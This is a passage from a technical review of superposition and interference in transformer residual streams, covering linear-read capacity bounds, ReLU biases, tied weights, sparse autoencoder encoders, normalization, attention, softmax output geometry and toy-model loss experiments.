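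*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of dimensions needed to recover a million features with k = 100 active as about 920 for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical transformer width, 4,096, lies between the two. The comparison illustrates the two formulas but does not prove that 4,096 dimensions are too few for linear recovery. The figures set the unspecified constants to 1. At k = 100, the theorem of Garg and colleagues also covers only tolerances above 2.2, which are too large to be useful for features with strengths up to 1.

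At that width, d = 4,096, and with the same tolerance and failure probability, Vompa's formula still guarantees a million correct readings for only up to 26 active features, and one correct reading for up to 96. More active features may be possible, since the formula gives a sufficient width, not a necessary one. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, Vompa found that a Gaussian approximation predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare.

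Trained models may not resemble this setting. Vompa's guarantee assumes that the directions are random and independent of which features are active. In a language model, features with related meanings are often active together, and their directions may be similar, which would raise interference above the random estimate. But training could also reduce interference between features that often occur together. Vompa calls the connection between the theorem and the workings of language models speculative.

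### What a bias and an activation function add

Garg and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, adding a ReLU to each read of the residual stream does not greatly increase the number of features that a reader can handle, so the missing ReLU is not the main limit in that case. They consider features that are on or off and readers of the form σ(Rᵢ · h + bᵢ), where σ is any increasing activation function. For the output to be positive on exactly the inputs that contain feature i, the number of dimensions must still be at least of the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k).

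An increasing function never reverses the order of its inputs. If σ(Rᵢ · h + bᵢ) is positive whenever the feature is present and never positive when it is absent, then Rᵢ · h must be higher in every case with the feature than in every case without it, so a threshold on the linear read would separate the two groups equally well. If some combination of other features makes the read higher in a case without the feature than in a case with it, no bias or ReLU can correct both readings. The condition that Ivanitskiy and colleagues derived for tied weights leads to a similar conclusion, since favourable signs at most roughly double the number of active features that a network tolerates.

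This is strong evidence that the lack of a ReLU for each feature does not by itself limit a residual stream to far fewer usable features than the toy model can hold. It is compatible with the toy model's result that superposition is useless for lowering the loss without the ReLU, because that loss adds up the false readings over all features.

Take a million features with 20 active at full strength, and let d = 4,096. Interference on each reading has a variance of about k/d = 0.0049 and a standard deviation of 0.07. That is small compared with the reading of 1 for a present feature. But the squared interference over all million readings comes to about

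nk/d = 4,900

while the squared strengths of the 20 active features add up to only 20. Rearranging the write vectors hardly improves this average, since even a tight frame gives nearly the same figure.

A ReLU without a bias removes the negative half of the interference. A bias of −0.14 (two standard deviations) removes nearly all the rest and reduces the error on absent features to about 28. The table extends this calculation to other biases. It treats interference as Gaussian and is not a published result.

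| Reader | Squared error on absent features | Squared error on the 20 active features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear read | 4,900 | 0.1 |
| ReLU without bias | 2,400 | 0.1 |
| ReLU, bias of two standard deviations | 28 | 0.5 |
| ReLU, bias of three standard deviations | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ReLU, bias of four standard deviations | 0.02 | 1.7 |
| Zero for every feature | 0 | 20 |

With a bias of two standard deviations, the total error is still slightly worse than reporting zero everywhere. With three, it falls to about 2. The ReLU makes a useless reconstruction good by turning almost a million small errors into exact zeros. It does nothing to separate present features from absent ones, which were already easy to tell apart at about 1 and about 0, with a typical error of 0.07.

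No linear reader can come close to this. Shi and colleagues show that a linear model's loss on equal, uncorrelated features cannot fall below v(n − d), even when its read vectors may differ from its write vectors. In the example, the error is therefore at least 19.9 out of 20. *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (2024) shows that when a large two-layer autoencoder ends in a linear layer, gradient descent on sparse Gaussian data follows the same course as on dense Gaussian data and ends with the same error, so the network does not benefit from the sparsity.

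The toy model has to output all n features, but no reader of the residual stream does. Garg and colleagues note that a following layer makes only as many linear reads as it has neurons. If an attention head's value map makes 128 reads of one feature each, their total squared interference is about 0.6. An MLP layer with 16,384 neurons would collect about 80, which is substantial, but the activation function on each neuron can remove part of it. The transformer therefore has nonlinearities where it makes the most reads. The output layer is a partial exception, since it makes one read for every token in the vocabulary before its softmax.

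Small errors can still matter if later layers add many of them together, and a mean error of 0.07 per reading doesn't measure how they combine. The calculation shows that the toy model's loss overstates the harm interference does to a component that reads a few features, so that loss cannot measure how much interference a transformer can tolerate.

### Read vectors and write vectors

The toy model also uses each write vector as a read vector, an assumption known as tied weights that has nothing to do with the ReLU. In a transformer, where the two can differ, the interference on feature i from feature j is

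(Rᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ

Two write vectors can overlap strongly without causing interference. Suppose the write vectors for French and music are 60 degrees apart in a plane, with an overlap of ½. With tied weights, a French text would give a music reading of ½. But a read vector for French can be perpendicular to the music write vector and scaled so that French at full strength reads 1. It then measures French exactly, whatever the strength of music. A read vector for music can be chosen the same way.

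In a plane this exact solution works for only two features, but a construction by Garg and colleagues shows that the freedom persists when features far outnumber dimensions. A simplified version starts with n nearly orthogonal unit vectors and adds two new axes to the space. Every write vector gets an extra component of 3 along one new axis, and every read vector gets an extra component of 3 along the other. Because these components lie on different axes, they add nothing to the dot product between any read vector and any write vector, so every reading is unchanged.

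The geometry is very different, however. Any two write vectors now have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, as do any two read vectors, while each feature's read and write vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. The toy model reads each feature with the same vector it writes with, so if it used these write vectors, it would read an absent feature at almost the strength of a present one. With separate read vectors, all n features can still be read.

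In this arrangement, the write vectors are more than three times as long as before. With 20 active features at full strength, the shared component adds up to 60, while everything else in the vector has a length of about 4.5. Normalization would leave little of the vector's fixed size for the information that distinguishes the features. Garg and colleagues prove that limiting the vectors' lengths rules out such arrangements: if no read or write vector is longer than 1 and the tolerance approaches zero, each feature's read and write vectors must point in the same direction, and different features' directions must be at right angles. Tied weights are therefore a reasonable approximation when lengths are tightly limited, but the transformer's architecture doesn't make them exact.

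Separate read vectors do not remove the limits on capacity, because the lower bound of nearly k² log n holds for any choice of read and write vectors. In a tight frame of unit vectors, the best linear readers are the write vectors multiplied by d/n, and Shi and colleagues calculate that these reduce the total squared error by a factor of n/d. As with the shortened write vectors of the linear toy model, the gain comes from shrinking every reading. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, the reading for a present feature is then 0.004 instead of 1. Tied weights do distort the toy model's prediction about how write vectors are arranged. A pattern of write vectors that has a high loss in the toy model may not harm a transformer, so cosine similarities between write vectors do not by themselves measure interference.

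### Sparse autoencoders as readers

Researchers often look for a model's features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sparse sums of many learned directions. Its encoder computes

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

and its decoder multiplies each entry of z by a direction and adds up the results. The rows of E are read vectors and the decoder's directions are write vectors. Garg and colleagues remark that the difference between the two has caused confusion about which of them is a feature's true direction. In their framework, a feature has both.

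Like the toy model's output layer, the encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies one linear read and one filter for each feature. The residual stream has no such filter, so the SAE adds one. Clean SAE features are evidence that the stream contains the information, but the model's own layers may never receive it in such a clean form.

The result of Garg and colleagues applies to the encoder because it takes a single step, and the ReLU does not exempt it from the worst-case limit for linear reads. In a related result, *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-step encoder fails to recover some sparse inputs whenever two or more features can be active and n exceeds d, even if compressed sensing guarantees that a better method would succeed. Before the nonlinearity, all n readings are linear functions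 of the same d numbers, and a function applied to each reading separately cannot correct the readings for every input. The theorem covers all sparse inputs, so it does not establish how often a one-step encoder fails on typical data. O'Neill and colleagues also trained encoders with more layers on activations from GPT-2, an early language model, and obtained features that were easier to interpret.

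Vompa proposes IHT-SAE, an encoder named after the compressed-sensing method iterative hard thresholding, which corrects its estimate over several steps. The encoder starts with the estimate of an ordinary one-step encoder that keeps only the k largest readings. It reconstructs the activation vector from that estimate, subtracts the reconstruction from the true vector, and reads the features from the remainder. It then adds these readings to its estimate, again keeps only the k largest, and repeats.

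The French text about music shows why this helps. Keeping the two largest readings gives an estimate of ½, ½ and 0, while the true values are 1, 1 and 0. This estimate accounts for half of the activation vector, and reading the other half gives ¼, ¼ and −½. Adding these readings to the estimate with a step size of 1 and again keeping the two largest values gives ¾, ¾ and 0. The next step gives ⅞, ⅞ and 0, and the estimate continues to approach the true values.

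Vompa tested the method on synthetic data with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions and reports that refinement recovered features that were not linearly accessible. Tests on CLIP, which processes images, and the language model Qwen3-4B compared the method with a one-step encoder and with MP-SAE, an existing design that picks one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. All encoders kept 32 features per input. The table gives the fraction of variance that each SAE explained in CLIP, and the increase in each model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations.

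| Encoder | Variance explained, CLIP | Increase in loss, CLIP | Increase in loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 iterations | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 iterations | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 iterations | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 iterations | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, iteration roughly halved the damage. On the language model, four iterations made almost no difference and more iterations made the result worse, while MP-SAE was clearly better than both alternatives. Vompa attributes this to a few extremely large activations in the language model, which a method that subtracts one feature at a time can remove before they distort the smaller ones. The explanation is plausible, but the test covered only one layer of one language model, using short children's stories, so it does not show that iteration solves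 interference in general.

Vompa also suggests that the limit on one-step encoders could explain why SAEs often fail on new combinations of familiar features. In experiments on synthetic data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the main cause was instead that the SAE had learned substantially wrong directions. When they replaced the SAE's encoder with an iterative method that solves each input from scratch, but kept the learned directions, the failures remained. When they gave the same method the true directions, it recovered the features almost perfectly.

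Nobody knows the true directions in a trained model, so evidence that an SAE has found them is indirect. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of increasing size on the outputs of two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 features. This agreement suggests that the directions reflect something real in the data, but a match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, and SAEs of different sizes could share the same errors. The paper's theory assumes that some decoder can recover the features from the activation vector, but not the stronger condition that linear reads can.

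That weaker assumption may also be the right one for transformers. A later layer can subtract what an earlier layer has identified, much as an iterative encoder does, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can do iterative sparse decoding. A model that did this could store features more densely than any single linear read can decode. It is unknown how much language models do this.

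## What normalization, attention and the output layer do to interference

Every layer reads the residual stream after normalization, which divides the whole vector by its own size. The capacity results for linear reads leave out this step. The division changes how strongly each feature is read but doesn't remove any interference. What happens to the interference afterwards depends on which part of the transformer reads the vector.

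### One divisor for the whole vector

Let r(h) be the root mean square of the entries of h, so that r(h) = ‖h‖/√d. The two common forms of normalization are

RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / r(h)

LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − m) / r(h − m) + β

Here m is the average of the entries of h, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. (In practice both forms add a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) LayerNorm subtracts m from each entry, a linear operation that removes one of the d directions. The next layer's weights can absorb γ and β. The only nonlinear step is the division, which uses a single number for the whole vector.

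Without γ, RMSNorm gives every vector the length √d. A read vector R then gives

R · RMSNorm(h) = (√d / ‖h‖) (R · h)

Normalization cannot filter interference out of the reading R · h. The reading is the sum of a signal and interference, and the division in normalization scales both by the same positive number, so their ratio stays the same, as Vompa points out. Negative readings stay negative, and the order of the readings at one position doesn't change.

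Normalization discards the overall scale of the feature strengths, which the toy model has to recover. If the French feature is the only one active, strengths of ½ and 1 give the same normalized vector. When several features are active, normalization preserves only the ratios between their strengths. A model could avoid this loss by keeping a large constant component in the stream, which would hold the divisor nearly fixed.

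### A threshold matched to the noise

Suppose that k features with random unit write vectors are active at full strength. The stream vector then has a length of about √k, so RMSNorm multiplies it by about √(d/k). This changes the standard deviation of the interference on a unit read from √(k/d) to 1, and the reading for a present feature from about 1 to about √(d/k). The table applies this to d = 4,096. The table and the error estimates that follow it are illustrations, not published results.

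| Active features | Present feature, before | Interference, before | Present feature, after | Interference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.06 | 16 | 1 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.13 | 8 | 1 |
| 256 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |

This matters for any later unit with a fixed threshold, such as a neuron with a negative bias. With 64 active features, a threshold halfway between a feature's absent and present values is 0.5 before normalization and 4 after it. Both thresholds are four standard deviations above zero, so about 32 in a million absent features would exceed either one by chance.

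With 256 active features and no normalization, the threshold of 0.5 is only two standard deviations above zero, so about 23,000 absent features exceed it. With normalization, the number of absent features above the threshold stays at about 32, but a present feature's average reading is now 4, so the threshold misses it half the time. Normalization keeps the rate of false readings constant, but the threshold misses more present features when many are active.

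### Interference between perpendicular features

Dividing by a common length also makes features affect one another even when their directions are exactly perpendicular, an effect that never occurs in the toy model. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) studies this effect for attention heads that need only one kind of information, such as a head that attends to the previous token and so needs only positions.

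Suppose the stream vector is a sum p + t + q, where p encodes the token's position, t its identity and q the identity of the token before it. If the three parts lie in independent subspaces, a linear map can isolate p. After normalization, however, the same map gives

p / ‖p + t + q‖

up to a constant. If p has length 1, q is zero and t is perpendicular to p, the result has length 0.71 when t has length 1 and 0.45 when t has length 2. The direction of p is intact, but its strength now depends on the token.

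The effect disappears only if the total length is the same for every combination of parts. Menary and colleagues prove that this requires each part to have a constant length, so that its possible values lie on a sphere, and to be perpendicular to all the others. A feature that is either on or off does not have constant length, because its length is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1, but a property with two values stored at +c and −c does. Such a property is an antipodal pair in which exactly one feature is always active, which is a much stricter condition than the sparsity that produces antipodal pairs in the toy model.

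When many features are active, much of the variation averages out. If the number of active features varies between 50 and 80, the divisor changes by a factor of only about 1.26.

Menary and colleagues propose QKV-Norm, which moves the normalization so that each head computes its queries, keys and values from the raw stream and then normalizes them. The parts then only need to be linearly independent, as they would without any normalization. This removes the dependence on the common length, but not the ordinary interference from overlapping directions, which enters the queries, keys and values before they are normalized.

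They also analysed how errors in the lengths of queries and keys affect attention. If a head gives nearly all its weight to one position, small errors have almost no effect until another position overtakes the first. The head then copies information from the wrong place, which they call circuit collapse. Errors in the keys' lengths can cause this, but an error in the query's length cannot do so by itself, because it multiplies every position's score by the same factor. If the best key points in the same direction as the query and a competing key of the same length is 17 degrees away, a relative error of about 4.5% in their lengths is enough to give the competing key the higher score.

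To estimate how sensitive a trained model is, Menary and colleagues trained small transformers on addition and subtraction problems such as 453 + 16 + 17 − (−846) = 1332, with one character per token. Training problems contained three, four or six integers of two or three digits. The main models had ten layers, 12 attention heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. The table gives the percentage of answer tokens that each model predicted correctly.

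| Test problems | Normalization before the linear maps | QKV-Norm |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 or 6 integers, as in training | 91.4 | 91.0 |
| 5 integers | 87.5 | 82.5 |
| 7, 8 or 9 integers | 66.7 | 46.8 |

The proposed normalization placement, QKV-Norm, removed a theoretical restriction but generalized worse than the standard placement. With the standard placement, 90% of the vectors that the heads attended to had lengths within 20% of the median. QKV-Norm allowed a wider spread, as the theory predicts.

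Menary and colleagues then added random errors to the lengths of queries, keys and outgoing messages in the standard model. Errors of 1% in all layers reduced accuracy by at least 10%. Errors of this size did little harm when added only to the queries and keys of heads that gave at least 95% of their weight to one position. In a separate test of such heads, 1% of the heads switched to another position once the errors reached 11%. In two variants of the model, the same share switched at errors of 7.5% and 5.5%.

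In these tests, Menary and colleagues measured sensitivity to artificial noise and did not directly observe interference between subspaces. Natural differences in length are also predictable from the input, so training can adapt the weights to them but not to random errors added after training. This would explain how a model can work well with lengths that vary by 20% and still lose accuracy from random errors of 1%.

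### Language models without normalization

If normalization were essential for limiting interference, removing it should make a language model much worse. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, first tested this on the smallest GPT-2 model. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

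They replaced the divisor in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, the average divisor over many tokens, which makes the step linear. Replacing all the divisors at once destroyed the model, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model for some steps after each change, adding a loss term that encouraged vectors at different positions to have similar sizes. As a control, they trained the original models for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place. The table gives the loss on held-out web text.

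| GPT-2 model | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer training did not close the gap, so normalization seems to give a small but lasting benefit. Two papers report similar results. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a model about the size of GPT-2 Small whose attention uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give a position exactly zero weight. Replacing all 25 normalization layers with fixed maps raised its loss by only 0.0087, although 5,000 extra training steps may have hidden part of the increase. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports that removing the normalization inside the blocks does little harm, but that the final normalization, just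 before the output layer, is harder to remove because it fixes the scale of the token scores.

Baroni and colleagues removed the final normalization, and their models became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, which measures their uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 on a broader collection of texts, compared with 2.44 for the original. The median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, so a few sequences with extremely confident errors caused nearly all of the difference.

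One cause of the overconfidence is the loss of confidence neurons, which sit in the last MLP layer, have large output weights and affect all token scores about equally. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, but these neurons can make predictions less certain by lengthening the stream vector, because the final normalization then shrinks the differences between scores. Disabling these neurons made no difference in the models without LayerNorm.

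Researchers often estimate an attention head's direct effect on a token score by treating the common divisor as fixed, which ignores how the divisor makes each part's effect depend on the other parts. In the same experiments, Baroni and colleagues found that the average error of this estimate in the original GPT-2 Small was 49% of the average size of the true effect. The error was zero in the version without LayerNorm.

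The interaction that Menary and colleagues describe is therefore substantial in a real language model, but GPT-2 models can learn to do almost as well without it. This supports treating the stream as a linear store with no hidden filter in its normalization. However, these models are small by current standards, and fine-tuning changed them. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector is normally almost ten times as long as the others, but this difference largely disappeared in the version without LayerNorm. A model with a fixed divisor has to control the lengths of its vectors in some other way.

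### Attention scores

An attention score depends on two noisy readings, one from the current position and one from the position that the head might copy from. Leaving out a constant, the score between positions t and s is

N(hₜ)ᵀ M N(hₛ), with M = W_Qᵀ W_K

If the features at position t have strengths xᵢ and those at position s have strengths yⱼ, this is proportional to

Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ yⱼ (Wᵢᵀ M Wⱼ)

In an attention score, every feature at one position can interact with every feature at the other. With 64 active features at each position, 4,096 pairs contribute to the score, though the head's function may depend on only one of them.

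The simplest case is a head that looks for earlier French text when the current text is French. Its query and key each contain one reading of the French feature, and the score is their product. With the values calculated above for 64 active features, each reading is about 8 if French is present and about 0 if it is absent, with interference of about 1 either way. The same query reading multiplies the key reading at every position, so as long as it is positive, only interference in the keys, which differs between positions, can change which position has the highest score.

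The softmax then suppresses much of this interference. Suppose one earlier position contains French and 1,000 others don't. The French position gets a score of 8, and interference makes the other scores vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The French position then receives about 64% of the attention, compared with 75% without interference. If the head doubles all its scores, the interference doubles too, but the French position now receives 99.9%. This happens because the exponential function turns differences between scores into ratios between weights, so larger scores can make the effect of many small errors negligible.

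This resembles the toy model's ReLU with a negative bias, except that the softmax filters positions instead of features. The softmax determines where the head reads, but doesn't affect the interference in what it reads there. It also can't reject every position, because the weights have to add up to 1. When the current text isn't French, the query contains mostly interference, so all scores are small and the head in this example spreads its attention almost evenly.

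### The value path

The value path does not filter what a head copies. Menary and colleagues show that when a head attends to a single position, any small error in that position's value passes in full to the head's output.

Attention spread over many positions reduces interference by averaging. Over 100 positions, independent interference with a standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.1. A feature that has strength 8 at every position keeps that strength, so averaging helps detect properties of a whole passage, such as its language. A feature that has strength 8 at only one of the 100 positions shrinks to 0.08, which is less than the remaining interference.

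Once a head writes a false reading into the stream, the error looks the same as a weak real feature. If a present feature reads 8 and the interference is 1, the copied error is one eighth as strong as a true feature. Each further copy adds new interference. If the errors are independent and each step adds the same amount relative to the signal, four copies in a row raise the typical error to one quarter of the signal. An MLP layer between two copies could remove the error, but the value path cannot.

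### Ten tokens on a circle

At the output layer, each token v has an output vector U_v, and its score is U_v · N(h). The training loss for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability after the softmax. An incorrect token can therefore have a high positive score without adding much to the loss, as long as the correct token's score is sufficiently higher. In the toy model, a positive output for an inactive feature is an error regardless of the other outputs.

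Suppose ten tokens have output vectors of length 1, spaced evenly 36 degrees apart in a plane. If the stream vector has length 1 and points in the direction of the correct token, that token scores 1 and its two neighbours each score cos 36° = 0.81, a margin of 0.19. Lengthening the stream vector or the output vectors increases this margin in proportion. The correct token's probability is 21% with the original scores, 77% when they are multiplied by 10, 96% by 20 and 99.99% by 50. The model can therefore predict the correct token with near certainty even when neighbouring output vectors overlap by 0.81.

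With the same ten unit arrows and no bias, one active feature in the toy model causes a total squared interference of 1.5, more than the error of 1 from reporting zero for every feature. A bias that makes full-strength readings exact would also give a reading of zero for every feature with a strength below 0.81.

The softmax arrangement works because only one token needs the highest score. Two tokens on opposite sides of the circle always have scores of equal size and opposite sign, so they can tie only at zero. Any nonzero vector that makes them tie gives higher scores to tokens between them. The plane can therefore represent two neighbouring tokens as the most plausible, but not two opposite ones. An antipodal pair in the toy model has the same weakness when both features are active.

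Interference from features unrelated to the next token also reaches the output. If the correct token's score is 8 and the scores of 50,000 other tokens vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the correct token's probability is only about 3.5%. Doubling the length of all output vectors raises it to 96%. The output layer can therefore overcome very many small errors by increasing its scale, much as an attention head can. An error large enough to put the wrong token first becomes worse as the scale grows, which fits the overconfident mistakes of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm.

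### More tokens than dimensions

The ten-token circle is an example of what theorists call neural collapse. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho found that when a classifier keeps training after it has learned its training data, each class's last-layer vectors converge on a single point. When the classes are equally common, these points form a regular simplex, such as an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron, in which all pairs of corners are equally far apart. A simplex with n corners needs at least n − 1 dimensions, so this result doesn't cover a language model with more tokens than dimensions.

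Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, extended the theory to that case. They treat the last-layer vectors as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any vector, and fix the lengths of both these and the output vectors at 1. They then let the scale of the scores grow without limit. The best output vectors form what they call a softmax code, which maximizes the smallest distance from any output vector to the convex hull of the others (the set of all their weighted averages). In two dimensions the solution is always a regular polygon, and for ten tokens the distance is 0.19, as in the circle example.

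In *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) showed that the softmax codes for n between d + 2 and 2d are exactly the arrangements in which no two vectors have a positive overlap. In the toy model with unit vectors, no bias and one active feature, interference is zero under the same condition. The softmax and ReLU losses therefore allow the same arrangements in this range, although neither derivation relies on the other.

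| Tokens or features (n) and dimensions (d) | Best arrangement under softmax loss at very large scale | Related arrangements in the ReLU toy model |
|---|---|---|
| n ≤ d + 1 | Regular simplex | Right angles for n ≤ d; triangle or tetrahedron for n = d + 1 |
| d + 2 ≤ n ≤ 2d | Any arrangement without positive overlap | The same, with one active feature and no bias |
| d = 2, any n | Regular polygon | Square, pentagon and hexagon |
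| n > 2d, d > 2 | No general solution known | Square antiprism; nearly tight frames in large networks |

At a finite scale, some of these codes have a lower softmax loss than others. Alcala and colleagues prove that the best codes consist of n − d simplexes in perpendicular subspaces. For five tokens in three dimensions, these are a triangle and an antipodal pair, as in the example of rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails. Six tokens in four dimensions can form either a tetrahedron and an antipodal pair, which is better at a large scale, or two triangles, which are better at a small one. The toy model's polytopes therefore also arise when the output is a softmax instead of a ReLU.

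However, a language model has far more than 2d tokens, and the theory gives much less detail in that case. Jiang and colleagues show that the dimension needed for a given margin grows only logarithmically with the number of classes. They also trained a 100-class image classifier with a ten-dimensional last layer, and its geometry approached the predicted one when they used a large scale.

The theory also doesn't determine which token takes which position. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier with a two-dimensional last layer on images of cars, trucks, cats and dogs. The best arrangement of the four classes is a square, and in all five runs cats and dogs were next to each other. When the researchers fixed the output vectors so that cats and dogs were at opposite corners, accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two assignments. Meaning therefore affects the arrangement,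 which cannot happen in a toy model with independent, interchangeable features.

Even with enough dimensions for a simplex, training may favour a more crowded arrangement. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies free last-layer vectors followed by several linear layers instead of one. A product of many matrices can give larger scores for the same total weight size if it uses few dimensions. With ten classes and ten extra layers, their formula gives a two-dimensional arrangement scores about 1,800 times as large as those of the simplex. In the limit of many layers, the best arrangement within the class they analyse is the evenly spaced circle, however wide the network is. They also show that random initialization in a wide network pushes training back toward the simplex. Their networks have neither residual connections nor activation functions, so the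 result is more a reason for caution about assuming a simplex than a prediction for transformers.

A more basic problem is that these theories assume one correct class for each input. In language, the same context can have many continuations, and two contexts with the same next token can differ in what else might have followed. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) grouped the vectors near the output of 14 language models by the next token. If the vectors had collapsed, those in the same group would be identical. Instead, 79 to 91% of the total variance lay within the groups in 13 of the models, and 69% in the other, GPT-2 XL.

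Abrahao argues that this variance is stored information about the context, and proves for a binary case that some of it is necessary whenever the choice between similar tokens depends on context. The measurement cannot separate useful information from interference, but it rules out complete collapse. Abrahao also shows that one common test for a simplex is invalid, because if n vectors have equal lengths after their mean is subtracted, their average cosine similarity is always −1/(n − 1), whatever their arrangement. Softmax codes may still describe how a model arranges its output vectors, but the residual stream those vectors read contains much more than the identity of the next token.

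## Toy-model experiments with other outputs, losses and data

The ReLU-output model has a ReLU for every feature, a squared error over all n outputs, features that occur independently of one another, and a single vector for both writing and reading each feature. Guo and colleagues still used all four in 2026. None of the four applies to a language model's residual stream, so any of them could explain a difference between its geometry and the toy model's. Experiments that change only one or two can narrow down the cause.

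### Other output functions

The most direct test is to replace the ReLU. Lad and Kostolansky (2023), in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, tried five other functions in networks with ten features in five dimensions and two features in one dimension. GELU and SiLU, smooth versions of the ReLU, also produced antipodal pairs. Tanh lets negative readings through and only limits their size. With tanh, the network stored the most important features and dropped the rest at every sparsity, almost exactly as the linear model does. Tanh is nonlinear, so nonlinearity alone is not enough for superposition in this setting. Superposition seems to depend on the output function removing negative readings.

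*Minor interpretability exploration 2*, an informal rerun with many more functions, also found the most superposition with one-sided functions that allow few or no negative outputs. For the sigmoid, whose output always lies between 0 and 1, Lad and Kostolansky found overlaps among all features as soon as the data had any sparsity, while the rerun found little beyond antipodal pairs. Neither study explains the difference. Both are small, but their agreement on one-sided functions fits the loss formulas, in which the ReLU favours antipodal pairs because it removes the loss from negative overlap.

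### A loss that covers only one feature

Most of the linear model's error comes from false readings of absent features. Roe and Goldstein (2025), in *Alternative Models of Superposition*, removed the ReLU and left those false readings out of the loss. Their network has 100 features in two dimensions. Each training example has one target feature with a strength between 0 and 1. Each of the other 99 features is present with probability p, at a strength of at most 0.1. The loss is the squared error of the target's reading alone.

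With p = 0.95, about 94 other features interfere with the target in a typical example, yet the network gave all 100 features a direction in the plane. Roe and Goldstein then activated one feature at a time and checked whether its own output was the highest. It was for 31 of the 100 features, compared with more than 50 when p = 0. The failures occurred when a neighbouring write vector was slightly longer than the correct one. Such errors are hard to avoid with so many vectors in a plane. If 100 vectors of equal length are 3.6 degrees apart, a neighbour's reading is 99.8% as high as the target's, so a neighbour that is 0.2% longer gives a higher reading than the target.

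A commenter who had tried almost the same loss at Apollo objected that ignoring inactive features makes the task "unrealistically easy", because a network has to read features with little error as well as store them. Another commenter said that restricting the loss felt like cheating, because the tightly packed vectors would cause many false readings under the ordinary loss. Roe and Goldstein agreed that the experiment works only because the loss selects the target, but they did not accept that this was cheating, since real models may well have an effective way to handle a lot of interference.

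A short calculation, which is not a published result, makes the objection more precise. With the best bias and p = 0.95, the expected error for a target feature i is

(1/12)(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + 0.0009 Σ_{j≠i} (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

This is the earlier linear loss with interference weighted about one ninetieth as much. With so little weight on interference, storing all 100 features gives a lower average error (0.029) than storing two at right angles and dropping the rest (0.082). But the formula contains only squared overlaps, so it does not reward telling features apart. Putting 50 features in exactly the same direction on each of two perpendicular axes gives the same loss as spacing all 100 evenly. At p = 0, all 100 could point the same way without any error. The distinct directions in the trained network therefore probably come from its random starting weights.

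The experiment shows that a linear model can store far more features than it has dimensions if the loss discounts interference. It is weaker evidence that a later layer could tell those features apart. Roe and Goldstein chose their loss partly because cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, also uses only the probability of the correct answer. But the softmax computes that probability from the scores of all the answers, so cross-entropy penalizes high scores for wrong answers.

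### Squared error compared with cross-entropy

Linda and Phil compare losses directly in a post and argue that squared error is a poor choice for toy models of superposition. Their network has no ReLU and no bias, and its read vectors can differ from its write vectors. Every feature is either on or off. They trained five networks for each loss with three, four and five features in two dimensions, with one feature active at a time.

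| Loss | Arrangement of the write vectors |
|---|---|
| Squared error | No consistent pattern, and some vectors nearly coincide |
| Fourth power of the error | Vectors avoid opposite directions as much as similar ones |
| Binary cross-entropy, a separate yes-or-no prediction for each feature | Well separated for three features; for four or five, two at right angles and the rest close to zero |
| Softmax cross-entropy, one prediction among all features | The clearest separation of all features |

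Linda and Phil calculated that arranging three features in a triangle gives exactly the same squared error as storing two and dropping the third. They correctly suspected that, with one active feature, every arrangement that uses all d dimensions has the same error. That error is 1 − d/n, even if two features share a write vector, so the earlier tie in the linear model also holds with separate read vectors. With squared error and a linear reader, the final arrangement therefore depends on the starting weights or on anything else that slightly favours one solution.

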